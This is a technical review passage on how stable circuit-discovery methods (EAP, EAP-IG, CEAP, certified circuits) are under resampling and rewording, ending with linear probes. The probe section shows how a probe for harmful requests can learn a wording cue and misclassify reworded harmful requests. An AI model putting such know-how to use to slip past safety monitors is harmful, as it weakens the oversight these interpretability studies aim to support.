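Patching every edge of GPT-2 small for 1,000 pairs of prompts would take over 32 million runs. Edge attribution patching (EAP), the method of Syed and colleagues, needs only two forward passes and one backward pass per pair, however many edges there are. It multiplies the change in what the edge carries by the gradient at the receiving end:

$\text{EAP}(u, v) = (z'_u - z_u)^{\top} \, \nabla_v L(x_{\text{clean}})$

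Here $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of node $u$ on the clean and corrupted prompts, $v$ is the node that receives them, and $L = -M$. The formula assumes that $M$ changes at a constant rate as the output of $u$ moves from its clean value to its corrupted one. If $M$ is flat near the clean value and drops steeply later, EAP gives the edge a score near zero even though patching it would lower $M$ a lot.

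EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) measures the gradient at $m$ points between the corrupted and clean prompts and takes the average:

$\text{EAP-IG}(u, v) = (z'_u - z_u)^{\top} \, \dfrac{1}{m} \displaystyle\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\left(x_{\text{corr}} + \tfrac{k}{m}(x_{\text{clean}} - x_{\text{corr}})\right)$

The blending happens in the tokens' vectors, as it does when integrated gradients score input words. Hanna and colleagues used five points.

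This made a big difference on subject-verb agreement. EAP underestimated the importance of the edge from the input to the first feed-forward block, and without that edge many heads had no input. Pruning then removed every edge from its 100-edge and 200-edge circuits, and its circuits stayed completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges. EAP-IG avoided this problem, but it is still an approximation. On another task, its circuits levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits from exact patching soon passed 0.8.

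Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error in this kind of estimate to the layers after the patched component, which respond non-linearly to the change. They add a second-order term that measures this curvature. On Llama-3.1-8B, applying the correction in five steps reduced the error by up to 82%. A score is less reliable when this term is large relative to the original estimate. The correction makes the score for each pair of prompts more accurate, but it can't remove real differences between pairs.

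### How much an edge's importance varies between prompts

Méloux and colleagues measured those differences on subject-verb agreement and two other tasks that are standard in circuit research. In indirect object identification (IOI), a prompt introduces two people, such as Mary and John, and ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to". The model has to supply "Mary". In Greater-Than, the model has to complete "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a number above 41.

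They first patched edges without approximation in GPT-2 small, on IOI and Greater-Than. Even then, the effect of an edge varied a lot from prompt to prompt, with a standard deviation often close to half the mean (a coefficient of variation of about 0.5). This variation is not an error, since the model may rely on an edge more heavily for some names or years than for others.

With EAP, the standard deviation of the scores often exceeded their mean. Méloux and colleagues describe this as approximation noise on top of the natural variation. EAP's scores generally varied less in absolute terms than the exact effects, but their average shrank even more, which raised the ratio of standard deviation to mean. This still makes it harder to tell which edges matter, because edges are selected by comparing their average scores.

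### How averaging and a cutoff turn small differences into different circuits

Averaging over prompts reduces the noise but does not eliminate it. Suppose the last edge to make the cutoff has a true average effect of 0.0100 and the next edge has 0.0095. If the standard deviation of each edge's effect equals its mean and the researchers use 100 prompts, each average has a standard error of 10% of its true value. The two edges will come out in the wrong order in about 36% of samples, assuming their errors are independent. With the smaller variation of the exact effects, the figure is 23%. Using 1,000 prompts lowers these figures to 13% and 1%.

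Each reversal at the cutoff removes one edge from the circuit and adds another, even though their averages barely moved. The same happens to SAE features close to the limit of the active budget. Pruning can make the change larger. If the dropped edge was the only input to an attention head, pruning also removes the head's outgoing edges and perhaps other nodes downstream. Edges far above the cutoff are unlikely to drop out, so two circuits can share their most important parts and still have a low Jaccard index.

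### What happened when the prompts changed

Méloux and colleagues ran EAP-IG repeatedly on GPT-2 small and on Llama-3.2-1B with and without instruction tuning. They varied the prompts by resampling the existing ones with replacement (bootstrapping), generating new datasets, or paraphrasing, and then compared the edges of the resulting circuits. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit's prediction differs from the full model's.

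| What changed | Mean Jaccard index | Mean circuit error | Jaccard index, same five cases | Circuit error, same five cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling | 0.561 | 0.440 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| New datasets | 0.790 | 0.300 | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

The last two columns average only the five combinations of model and task that all three tests cover, because the researchers did not paraphrase the subject-verb prompts. On these five, the advantage of paraphrased prompts over new datasets in circuit error almost disappears, and bootstrap resampling looks even worse. Two circuits of equal size share about 89% of their edges at an index of 0.80, and about 60% at 0.43.

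Later papers cite this work for a stronger effect of wording than its current tables support. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) cites it for the observation that paraphrased prompts "can yield dramatically different circuits". In the tables, paraphrasing changed the circuits much less than bootstrap resampling did, and about as much as generating new prompts. Wu and colleagues also have their own evidence that circuits depend on the template, but it concerns larger changes of sentence structure.

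The low figure for bootstrap resampling is puzzling. The bootstrap is meant to imitate drawing a fresh sample, so resampled and new datasets of the same size should change an average by similar amounts. Resampling also shouldn't change the average circuit error much, yet for Llama-3.2-1B on IOI, the error was 0.66 with bootstrap resampling and 0.15 with new datasets. The two tests probably differed in some other way, such as the source or number of prompts. Méloux and colleagues used both an existing IOI dataset and a program that generates new examples, which may partly explain the difference. The gap between 0.43 and 0.75 is therefore a poor estimate of the effect of resampling alone.

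Many of the circuits were also tiny. The search stopped as soon as the selected edges connected the input to the output, whether or not the circuit reproduced the model's behaviour well. In a separate comparison of settings, the standard version of EAP-IG found circuits of seven edges for both Llama models on IOI. Two circuits of that size that share six edges have a Jaccard index of 0.75, and two that share five have an index of 0.56. GPT-2 small had a perfect index of 1.00 on subject-verb agreement, but its circuit there had only one edge.

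Small circuits also make it harder to judge the effect of model size. Méloux and colleagues report that circuits were less stable in the larger models. On IOI, bootstrap resampling gave an index of 0.67 for GPT-2 small but 0.39 and 0.34 for the Llama models. With new datasets, the figures were much closer, at 0.88, 0.86 and 0.76.

Details irrelevant to the task can change the circuit a method finds. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) ran EAP several times on IOI, varying only the names in the prompts, and found that the method was sensitive to them. A person would solve the task the same way regardless of the names.

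### What happened when the settings changed

Researchers must also choose how to score the edges, how to combine scores from different prompts, and what to replace the original activations with. Méloux and colleagues tried seven combinations of these choices on the same data and compared each resulting circuit with the median circuit, the most typical of the seven. The table gives their results for the instruction-trained Llama model on Greater-Than. The numbers of shared edges are calculated from the circuits' sizes and the Jaccard index.

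| Scoring method | How scores combine | Replacement activation | Edges | Shared with median circuit | Jaccard index | Circuit error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | Sum | Average over prompts | 28 | 28 (median circuit) | 1.000 | 0.19 |
| EAP-IG | Sum | Corrupted prompt | 16 | 16 | 0.571 | 0.20 |
| Gradients at the two endpoints only | Sum | Corrupted prompt | 16 | 13 | 0.419 | 0.20 |
| EAP | Sum | Corrupted prompt | 23 | 15 | 0.417 | 0.20 |
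| EAP-IG | Sum | Average at each position | 33 | 14 | 0.298 | 0.41 |
| EAP-IG, blending internal activations | Sum | Corrupted prompt | 17 | 4 | 0.098 | 0.20 |
| EAP-IG | Median | Corrupted prompt | 10 | 3 | 0.086 | 0.20 |

The circuits in the bottom two rows have little in common with the median circuit. The lowest index on IOI was 0.071, where the two circuits shared a single edge. A low index can also come from a difference in size. The 16-edge EAP-IG circuit lies entirely inside the median circuit, but its index is only 0.571. In the other Llama model, one method found a 448-edge IOI circuit that contained all seven edges of the median circuit, and the index was 0.016.

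The circuit errors in the table are almost identical for circuits that barely overlap. The model may have several routes to the answer, with each circuit capturing a different one. The IOI results suggest another explanation. All five IOI circuits that used corrupted prompts as the replacement had an error of 0.69, although they ranged from 3 to 12 edges. They disagreed with the full model on 69% of prompts, so they captured little of its behavior. They may have been too small to affect the output, in which case the error depended mainly on the activations in the rest of the model.

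Varying several settings at once in GPT-2 small gave a more reassuring result. Only 464 of the 32,491 edges appeared in any of the 330 circuits for Greater-Than. The paper's list of frequencies has four edges that appeared in more than 80% of the circuits, though a caption puts the number at seven. The circuits seem to share a small, stable set of edges, while a much larger set varies between them. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), which covers models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, reports a similar contrast. Edges common to different groups of inputs were much more stable across three draws of prompts than edges specific to one group, which appeared in only one or two of the draws. Part of this contrast is expected, because an edge that scores well above the cutoff is likely to appear in every group and every draw.

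Another setting is the strength of the corruption. Méloux and colleagues corrupted prompts by adding random noise to the tokens' vectors and found that the circuit changed with the amount of noise. Overlap was most erratic at an amplitude of about 0.2. They point out that changing the amount of noise changes the question being asked about the model, so the answers need not match. If a researcher reports only one amplitude, readers can't tell how much the answer depends on it.

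Such choices also affect the circuits found with exact patching. ACDC, an earlier method, works backward from the output and removes edges whose patching makes little difference. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* kept ACDC's threshold fixed and changed only the order in which the method examined the attention heads within each layer, and the resulting circuits varied substantially.

### Scoring edges by conductance

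Wu and colleagues propose a scoring method that they call conductance-based edge attribution patching (CEAP). Like EAP-IG, it moves from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in $K$ small steps. For one number $a$ carried by an edge, the two scores are

$\text{EAP-IG: } \dfrac{a^K - a^0}{K} \displaystyle\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \dfrac{\partial M(x^k)}{\partial a} \qquad \text{CEAP: } \displaystyle\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \left(a^{k+1} - a^k\right) \dfrac{\partial M(x^k)}{\partial a}$

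where $a^k$ is the value at step $k$. EAP-IG gives every gradient the same weight, as if $a$ changed at a constant rate. CEAP weights each gradient by how much $a$ changed during that step.

Wu and colleagues prove that CEAP satisfies additive order preservation, which EAP-IG does not. This property requires that, when the output is a sum of separate branches, a branch gets a larger absolute score than another if patching it changes the output more. They use an example with two branches to show that EAP-IG can fail this requirement. The table shows the first branch as the input moves from 0 to 3.

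| Input moves from | Change in $a$ | Gradient | Change × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 1 to 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 to 3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Whole path | 5/3 | 2/3 (average) | 2/3 |

CEAP adds up the last column and gets 2/3, which is exactly how much this branch changes the output. EAP-IG multiplies the total change by the average gradient and gets 5/3 × 2/3 = 10/9. It gives the branch credit for the middle stretch, where $a$ moved the most but had no effect. The second branch changes steadily, and both methods correctly score it at 1. EAP-IG therefore ranks the branches in the wrong order. (The paper prints both EAP-IG scores three times too large, which doesn't affect the ranking.)

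To test whether this makes circuits more stable, Wu and colleagues drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and compared the circuits from each pair of samples. They used the same three tasks in two GPT-2 and two Pythia models, with up to 2.8 billion parameters. CEAP's circuits overlapped more than EAP-IG's or about as much, depending on the model, task and template. The researchers plot the overlaps but give no overall figure for the improvement. CEAP's circuits were not consistently more faithful than EAP-IG's.

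A modest gain is about what one would expect. The proof covers outputs that are simple sums, but a real model combines its branches in more complicated ways. The edges' exact effects differ from prompt to prompt, and more accurate estimates will preserve those differences. Wu and colleagues also examined each template separately, so their test leaves out the variation that comes from mixing templates.

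In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) average gradients over several paraphrases of each prompt, without using corrupted prompts. They then look for directions that the averages share, and rank heads and feed-forward weights by how much they contribute to those directions. On GPT-2 small, the ten top-ranked heads for IOI all belonged to the circuit that earlier researchers had found by hand. Averaging should make the ranking less sensitive to wording, but it would also hide cases where the model processes two paraphrases differently.

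### Whole blocks and single neurons

The stability of a circuit also depends on the size of its parts. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. Each circuit contained the top-scoring 10% of units. They then measured what share of the units in a prompt's circuit appeared in at least half of the circuits for that task.

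The median was 88.6% when the units were attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks, and 3.9% when they were individual neurons. Circuits made of the larger units seem far more stable, but they are barely specific to their task. Removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on it by only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than removing the circuits of other tasks. Neuron circuits were more specific. In the two Gemma models, feed-forward blocks made up at least 93% of the circuits built from larger units. Gemma 2 2B has only 26 such blocks, and a circuit has room for 23 units, so two circuits made up entirely of feed-forward blocks would have to share at least 20.

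Li and Subramani also compared EAP-IG with relevance patching, which uses a different rule to trace credit back through the layers. For the same task, the two methods' circuits of heads and blocks had an average Jaccard index of 0.23. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an index of 0.56, so the choice of method affected the circuit more than the choice of task did.

### Small models and simple tasks

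All this evidence comes from models much smaller than the ones people now use as assistants. Méloux and colleagues measured exact effects only in GPT-2 small, and their largest model has about a billion parameters. The tasks are also simple. Most prompts come from templates, the answer is a single word or number, and changing a name, a year or a noun's ending produces a matching corrupted prompt.

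A safety auditor would more likely want the circuit behind a refusal or a deceptive reply. These behaviours extend over many tokens, and it is unclear which corrupted prompt to pair with a long conversation. Two auditors could reasonably choose different prompts, and the experiments with noise suggest that they might then find different circuits.

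## Circuits under rewording: different computations or different descriptions of one

Two wordings of the same task can produce two different circuits, either because the model computes the answer differently or because the discovery method picks out different edges of the same computation. Two studies from June 2026 favour opposite explanations. The distinction matters for oversight because an auditor would need several circuits if the computations differ, but could rely on any one of them if the computation is the same.

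### Templates whose circuits barely overlap

Wu and colleagues studied subject-verb agreement, indirect object identification (IOI) and Greater-Than in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. For each task, they took 1,000 prompts written in various templates and found a separate circuit for each prompt. They made the circuits large enough for average faithfulness to be within 0.2 of a perfect score, except for IOI in GPT-2 small, where even 6,000 edges, about a fifth of the model's edges, were not enough.

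For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two groups. Circuits shared many edges within a group but almost none across groups. Templates also affected the circuits in the other combinations of model and task.

Wu and colleagues argue that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because people can phrase the task in too many ways to test and the model may use an unknown circuit on an untested template. They argue that an edit to a known circuit may therefore fail on a new wording.

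The argument depends on new templates continuing to produce new circuits. But the paper lists 30 versions of the subject-verb templates, and the circuits in GPT-2 small fell into only two groups. If the circuits for further templates mostly fell into those same two groups, two circuits might give a nearly complete account.

The templates also differ in which noun the next verb must agree with. After "The senator from the cities", it is the first noun. After "The teachers the parent" (as in "The teachers the parent likes are strict"), it is the last noun, so the model predicts the verb at the token that shows whether it should be singular. When the relevant noun comes earlier, attention has to carry this information forward. This difference might explain the two groups, although Wu and colleagues did not test it. If so, the circuits differ because the sentences need different processing, and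 we can infer little from the result about ordinary paraphrases.

### An edit that seemed to have the opposite effect

Wu and colleagues also took circuits from two prompts and tested each on the other prompt. As in a faithfulness test, they held all edges outside the circuit at their corrupted values. The score is the probability of the right verb forms minus that of the wrong ones.

| What produced the answer | "The senators like to watch television shows and" | "The teachers the parent" |
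|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.353 | 0.120 |
| The prompt's own circuit | 0.336 | 0.072 |
| The other prompt's circuit | 0.257 | −0.224 |

The negative score has a simpler explanation than the reversal they propose, in which a circuit meant to encourage one verb form encouraged the other. The circuit may have carried no useful information, which would leave the output at the corrupted prompt's score. That score would normally be negative, because the corrupted prompt, "The teachers the parents", calls for the opposite verb form. The comparison omits the corrupted prompt's score, so the result shows that the edit failed but not that it pushed the model toward the wrong verb form.

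In the other direction, the borrowed circuit worked fairly well, scoring 0.257 compared with the full model's 0.353. Yet the two circuits, with 712 and 754 edges, share only about 164. Borrowing failed in one direction and had considerable success in the other, even though the overlap was the same.

### Sparse models

Some researchers train models in which most weights are zero, because these sparse models have smaller circuits. Wu and colleagues checked whether sparsity also makes a model reuse one circuit for every template. They used two Python tasks: closing a string with the matching quotation mark, and continuing the code after "else" or "elif".

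On the quotation task, circuits from different templates overlapped less in a sparse model with 3.7 million non-zero weights (average Jaccard index 0.31) than in the ordinary model closest to it in test performance (0.37). On the other task, the index was 0.39 in both models. Making the models sparser raised the overlap between templates, from 0.36 to 0.45 on the "else" task. But it also raised the overlap between circuits for different tasks, so the sparser models may have been using the same few parts for every task.

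These results also show that overlap between templates is not always near zero. The circuits contained about 5.2% of the edges, and two random circuits of that size would have an overlap index of only about 0.03.

### Families of prompts

A template can change the information that passes between components even if the components stay the same. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, trace a circuit for each prompt from a single run of the model. Their method starts from the score that determines how much an attention head at token $d$ attends to token $s$:

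$A'_{ds} = x_d^{\top} \Omega \, x_s = \displaystyle\sum_k (x_d^{\top} u_k) \, \sigma_k \, (v_k^{\top} x_s)$

Here $x_d$ and $x_s$ are the two tokens' activations and $\Omega$ is a table of weights belonging to the head. The sum splits the score into channels, each with a pair of directions, $u_k$ and $v_k$, and a strength, $\sigma_k$. Earlier components influence the head by writing along these directions, and Franco and colleagues call each such contribution a signal. They remove the most important signals one by one until the head stops attending to the token. Then they repeat the procedure on the attention heads that wrote those signals.

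On IOI, the circuits formed distinct families. In GPT-2 small, the families depended heavily on the order of the names, that is, whether "Mary and John" or "John and Mary" came before "John gave a bottle of milk to". In Pythia-160M, they depended on smaller wording changes. Heads received different signals in different families, which Franco and colleagues link to different ways of identifying the right name. When they tested IOI in four languages, the model reused components across languages, but the signals were often specific to one language. Closely related languages tended to have more similar circuits.

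This shows what changed, so it is better evidence than low overlap alone that the computations differ. But Franco and colleagues did not test whether a circuit found on one family of prompts would work on another.

### Different circuits for common and rare words

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* supports the opposite explanation. The researchers kept the template fixed and varied only how common the words were. In the copying task, the model should predict "D" after a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C". Each prompt drew its words from one of four frequency bands, or from a control mixture of all four. The researchers ran the discovery method ACDC three times for each of these five conditions in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

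In the largest model, circuits from the same band overlapped only slightly more than circuits from different bands, with average Jaccard indices of 0.385 and 0.366. So although only 27% of a circuit's edges appeared under all five conditions, this is weak evidence that the circuits were specialized.

The team then ran a cross-condition transfer test:

1. Find a circuit separately for each condition.
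2. Run each circuit on test prompts from every condition, holding all other edges at their corrupted values.
3. Separate the edges that appear under all five conditions (the universal core) from those that appear under only one.
4. Add one condition's own edges to the core, and measure how much accuracy rises on that condition and on the others.
5. Calculate the ratio of the two rises:

$\text{transfer efficiency} = \dfrac{\text{average rise in accuracy on the other conditions}}{\text{rise in accuracy on the edges' own condition}}$

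A ratio near 1 means the apparently specialized edges help about as much on other conditions as on their own, and a ratio near 0 means they help only on their own. In the largest model, accuracy rose by 75.6 percentage points on the edges' own condition and by 73.3 points on the others, a ratio of 0.97. The ratio was 0.81 in the smallest model and at least 0.93 in the rest. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by only 1 to 3 points.

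The researchers call this phantom specialization, meaning that the circuits look different but do the same job. They suggest that models have redundant connections, and that small differences between inputs determine which of these connections ACDC keeps.

They also looked for a core that works for every condition. In every model above 70 million parameters, edges shared by at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the gap in accuracy between the universal core and the full circuit. This looser three-of-five rule matters because the universal core alone recovered only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy in the largest model.

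The same pattern appeared in a smaller study of subject-verb agreement, with another 75 circuits. Transfer efficiency was between 0.94 and 0.99 across the three bands that the team could match for word length.

### Remaining differences between the bands

Some specialization may be real. On the copying task, the added edges helped their own condition by 1.6 to 2.9 points more than the other conditions, a statistically significant advantage in all five models. The team attributes this advantage to using corrupted values for the excluded edges, because it disappeared when they set those edges to zero. But zeroing left the three largest models near chance, where a difference would be hard to see. When the team used average values instead, the advantage in those models grew to 5 to 7 points, though it was not statistically significant.

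Circuits found on rarer words also transferred better to more common words than the other way around. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on the more common words, while circuits from the two more common bands scored 71.7% on the rarer words. The rare-word circuits were slightly larger and tended to include the edges of the common-word circuits. An auditor who looked for a circuit using only common words could therefore miss edges that matter for rare ones. But for subject-verb agreement the direction reversed in four of the five models, so the pattern does not seem to be general.

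Swapping activations between bands also supports a shared mechanism. In the four larger models, replacing the activation at the final token with one from a prompt in another band made the model give that prompt's answer at least 94% of the time. This worked best in late layers, such as layer 23 of 24 in one model. By then the model may already have found the answer, so the swap shows that the model stores the answer in a compatible form across bands, but not that it computes it the same way.

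### Edge-level and source-level tests

Whether a circuit seems to work also depends on how strictly researchers isolate it. Suppose a circuit contains an edge from head A to head B. An edge-level test lets head A send clean information only to head B. A source-level test lets head A send it to every later component, including those that the circuit doesn't connect to head A. The Darmstadt team says that most circuit studies use the looser, source-level test.

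The universal core's accuracy was higher at source level than at edge level, by 22 points in the smallest model and 85 points in the largest, where it rose from about 12% to about 97%. The core includes edges from many components, so source-level testing, which restores everything those components send out, puts back much of what ACDC had removed. These figures apply to the core, which is incomplete, and the full circuits in the larger models already scored well at edge level.

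A source-level transfer test is therefore weak evidence that two circuits do the same job. One circuit might work on the other's prompts only because the test restored connections that the circuit does not contain.

### Checking that the test can fail

To check whether the transfer test can fail, the researchers built a case in which it should fail. They trained ten very small models on prompts that begin with one of two cues. After one cue, the model has to find an earlier copy of a token in the prompt and give the token that followed it. After the other, it has to ignore everything after the cue except the final token, and look up that token's partner in a table it memorized during training.

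Seven models learned both the copying rule and the memorized rule. The researchers switched off the attention heads in every layer but the first and, in a separate test, the feed-forward blocks. In six of the models, switching off the heads damaged only the copying rule, and switching off the blocks damaged only the memorized one. This confirmed, before the researchers looked for circuits, that the two rules relied on different parts of those six models.

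In those six models, circuits for the same rule had an average Jaccard index of 0.79 and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules had an index of 0.21, and adding one rule's edges did not help with the other (transfer efficiency −0.06). The test can therefore detect separate mechanisms when one relies on attention and the other on feed-forward blocks.

Mechanisms would be harder to separate if they shared most of their heads, as those for Franco and colleagues' prompt families may. ACDC also keeps or removes an edge at every token position at once, so the circuit would look unchanged if a new template moved a name and the model used the same edge at a different position.

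### Whether the two results conflict

The measurements are compatible because replacing a common word with a rare one leaves the steps of a copying task the same, whereas a new template can change which noun matters and where it appears. In the Pythia models, circuits from the same band were hardly more alike than circuits from different bands, so most of the variation was noise. In GPT-2 small, Wu and colleagues' circuits overlapped substantially within each group and hardly at all between groups, a pattern that noise alone would not produce.

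The conclusions conflict. Wu and colleagues infer different computations mainly from low overlap, and the Darmstadt results show that this inference can fail. Wu and colleagues report running circuits from one template on another only for the pair of prompts about senators and teachers. The Darmstadt team did not compare different wordings. Its closest test was removing the ten filler words from the copying prompts in Pythia-160M. Circuits from the long and short versions had a Jaccard index of 0.54, and each kept about 97% of its accuracy on the other version.

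Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, come closest to running the missing test. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the syntax, the complexity or the subject matter. They found a circuit for each variant in GPT-2 small and in two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, then ran it on related variants. The shortfall when the circuit from variant $i$ replaces variant $j$'s own is

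$\Delta_{i \to j} = f(C_j, D_j) - f(C_i, D_j)$

where $f(C, D)$ is the faithfulness of circuit $C$ on test prompts $D$. They counted a failure only if this shortfall was larger than the variation they estimated by bootstrap resampling.

| Task | Transferred both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
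| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All pairs | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The evidence supports both views, and which one holds seems to depend on the task and on what changes in the prompt. Circuits for sequence completion, which resembles the Darmstadt copying task, always transferred. On IOI, 18 of the 21 pairs failed in at least one direction, which is consistent with the prompt families that Franco and colleagues found.

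Transfer in only one direction is harder to interpret. One computation may include the other, as when a circuit for adding three numbers also works for two, or the computations may partly overlap.

Many of these variants are also not rewordings. In entity binding, which supplies 101 of the 136 pairs, the model reads a list such as "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C" and has to say what a particular box contains. Some variants differ only in which item the question concerns. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first item had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. That is a large failure, but asking about a different box is not a paraphrase.

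The amount of overlap predicted transfer poorly. The median Jaccard index was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way and 0.45 for pairs that did not transfer. Without running the circuits, an auditor could have learned little from overlap about whether a pair transferred both ways or only one.

### Grouping prompts before looking for a circuit

A circuit can have high faithfulness without describing a single mechanism. Rai and colleagues mixed equal numbers of addition and entity-binding prompts and found one circuit for the mixture in Llama-3.1-8B. Its faithfulness was 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, compared with 0.92 and 0.60 for circuits found on each task alone. Each separate circuit failed on the other task, with scores of −0.17 and 0.12. Nearly all of the mixed circuit's edges also appeared in one or both of the separate circuits,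 so it was largely a combination of the two.

The same thing could happen when researchers mix templates. It also means that a shared core's accuracy on every condition does not prove there is a single mechanism. Stronger evidence is that circuits found on one condition also work on others.

Rai and colleagues' remedy, Data-driven Circuit Discovery, groups the prompts before looking for circuits. The version they tested scores every edge for each prompt and keeps the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total score. It then compresses each prompt's set into 20 numbers and uses them to cluster similar prompts. Finally, an ordinary discovery method finds a circuit for each group.

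This worked well when the prompts came from different tasks. Every group contained prompts from only one task, although the algorithm had no task labels. For variants of one task, it did best on the seven pairs whose circuits had failed in both directions. All the IOI prompts and 87% to 99% of the entity-binding prompts went into groups dominated by one variant, compared with 50% under random assignment. The groups' circuits clearly divided the variants between them in four of the seven cases, and less clearly in a fifth. Random groups also showed a division in two cases.

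For the other 129 pairs, grouping was not consistently better than splitting the prompts at random. Rai and colleagues' automatic method made too many groups, so they had to set the number of groups to the known number of variants, which an auditor would not know. It is also unclear how to assign a new prompt to a group when the system is in use.

The groups are based on edge scores, so phantom specialization could separate prompts that the model processes in the same way. Rai and colleagues treat the groups as hypotheses. Running each group's circuit on the other groups' prompts, with an edge-level test, would help check these hypotheses.

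### Certifying a circuit against changes to the prompts

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, look for edges that do not depend on a handful of prompts. They delete each prompt with probability $p$, run a discovery method on the remaining prompts, and repeat this 1,000 times. They include an edge in the certified circuit if there is strong statistical evidence that it would appear in more than a share $\tau$ (for example, 90%) of such runs. If the evidence is too weak to include the edge or rule it out, the method abstains and leaves the edge out.

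The guarantee comes from a simple observation. A changed prompt can affect a run only if the prompt survives the deletion. If someone adds, removes or replaces $r$ prompts, all of those prompts drop out of a run with probability $p^r$, and the change then has no effect. An edge's share of the runs can therefore fall by at most $1 - p^r$. A share above $\tau$ stays above one half if

$\tau - (1 - p^r) \ge \dfrac{1}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad r = \left\lfloor \dfrac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$

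where the brackets mean rounding down. For IOI, Anani and colleagues used $\tau = 0.90$ and $p = 0.95$, which gives a guarantee against nine changes.

They state that the certified circuit stays the same after such changes, but their proof guarantees only that its edges would still appear in most runs. Suppose an edge appears in 91% of runs. After nine changes, its share could fall to 54%, which is still a majority but no longer meets the 90% rule. Someone who repeated the whole procedure on the changed prompts could then get a circuit without that edge.

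The method did produce smaller circuits. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the certified circuit answered every test prompt correctly with 12.9% of the model's edges, while the ordinary method, EAP-IG, needed 30%. On a harder version that added distracting clauses to the test prompts, the certified circuit was right 91% of the time and the ordinary circuit 85%. The full model was right only 79% of the time, so the certified circuit must have answered some prompts correctly that the model got wrong, and it does not faithfully describe the model on those prompts.

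The guarantee covers any kind of change to a prompt, including paraphrase, but only for a limited number of prompts. The language experiments used 100 prompts per task, and the largest guarantee covered 59 changes, so it would not apply if someone reworded all 100. A guarantee that large requires a deletion rate of 99%, which leaves one prompt per run on average and none in 37% of runs.

Certification could also discard real mechanisms if different prompts use different circuits. Suppose half the prompts use one circuit, half use another, and each run contains a single prompt. An edge found in only one circuit would appear in about half the runs, far below the required 90%. The certified circuit would contain only the edges the two circuits share, which would be almost none for Wu and colleagues' two groups of subject-verb templates. An auditor who suspects more than one mechanism would have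 to group the prompts first and certify a circuit for each group. Each group would need enough prompts for the discovery method to work after most of them had been deleted.

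## Probes and steering vectors under rewording

A probe or a steering vector depends on a single direction in a model's activations, whereas a circuit involves many components. Researchers choose that direction using one collection of prompts and then apply it to inputs that other people wrote. If rewording changes the activations, the probe may give a wrong result and the steering vector may have the wrong effect.

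### How a probe can learn the wrong cue

A linear probe converts an activation $h$ into a probability:

$p(h) = \sigma(w^{\top} h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \dfrac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$

Here $w$ is a list of weights, one for each number in the activation, and $b$ is an offset. To train the probe, researchers run the model on $N$ labelled texts and record one activation for each, often at the last token. They then adjust $w$ and $b$ to minimise

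$L = -\dfrac{1}{N} \displaystyle\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left[ y_i \log p(h_i) + (1 - y_i) \log\left(1 - p(h_i)\right) \right]$

where $y_i$ is 1 for, say, a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one. The model itself does not change.

Suppose an activation has only two numbers. The first is 1 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones. The second is 3 if the request begins with "How to" and 0 if it doesn't. In the training set, all harmful requests begin with "How to" and none of the harmless ones do, so every activation is either (1, 3) or (0, 0). Both numbers predict the label perfectly, but training puts three times as much weight on the second because it varies more. One possible result is $w = (1, 3)$ and $b = -5$.

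| Request | In the training set? | Activation | Score | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, "How to" | Yes | (1, 3) | 5 | 0.993 |
| Harmless, other wording | Yes | (0, 0) | −5 | 0.007 |
| Harmless, "How to" | No | (0, 3) | 4 | 0.982 |
| Harmful, other wording | No | (1, 0) | −4 | 0.018 |

The probe misclassifies both new kinds of request. Test examples from the same collection would not reveal these errors, because they would share the coincidence. Adding both missing kinds to the training set would fix the problem, since harmful and harmless requests would then differ on average only in the first number.

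### Truth probes on unfamiliar text

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues at Meta and the University of Zurich tested whether models still separate true statements from false ones when the text looks unusual. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025), they report training over 2,000 probes on ten models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They used a collection of simple true and false statements (True-False) and three question-answering benchmarks, including MMLU, which covers school and professional subjects. They altered the texts in five ways:

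| Edit | How it works | Does the statement stay true or false? |
|---|---|---|
| Typos | One to five random character changes | Yes, unless they destroy a key word |
| Punctuation noise | A stray symbol every 5 to 25 characters | Yes |
| Odd word order | "Much to learn, you still have" | Yes |
| Translation | Machine translation into French or Spanish | Yes, if accurate |
| Negation | The statement in the negative | No, it reverses |

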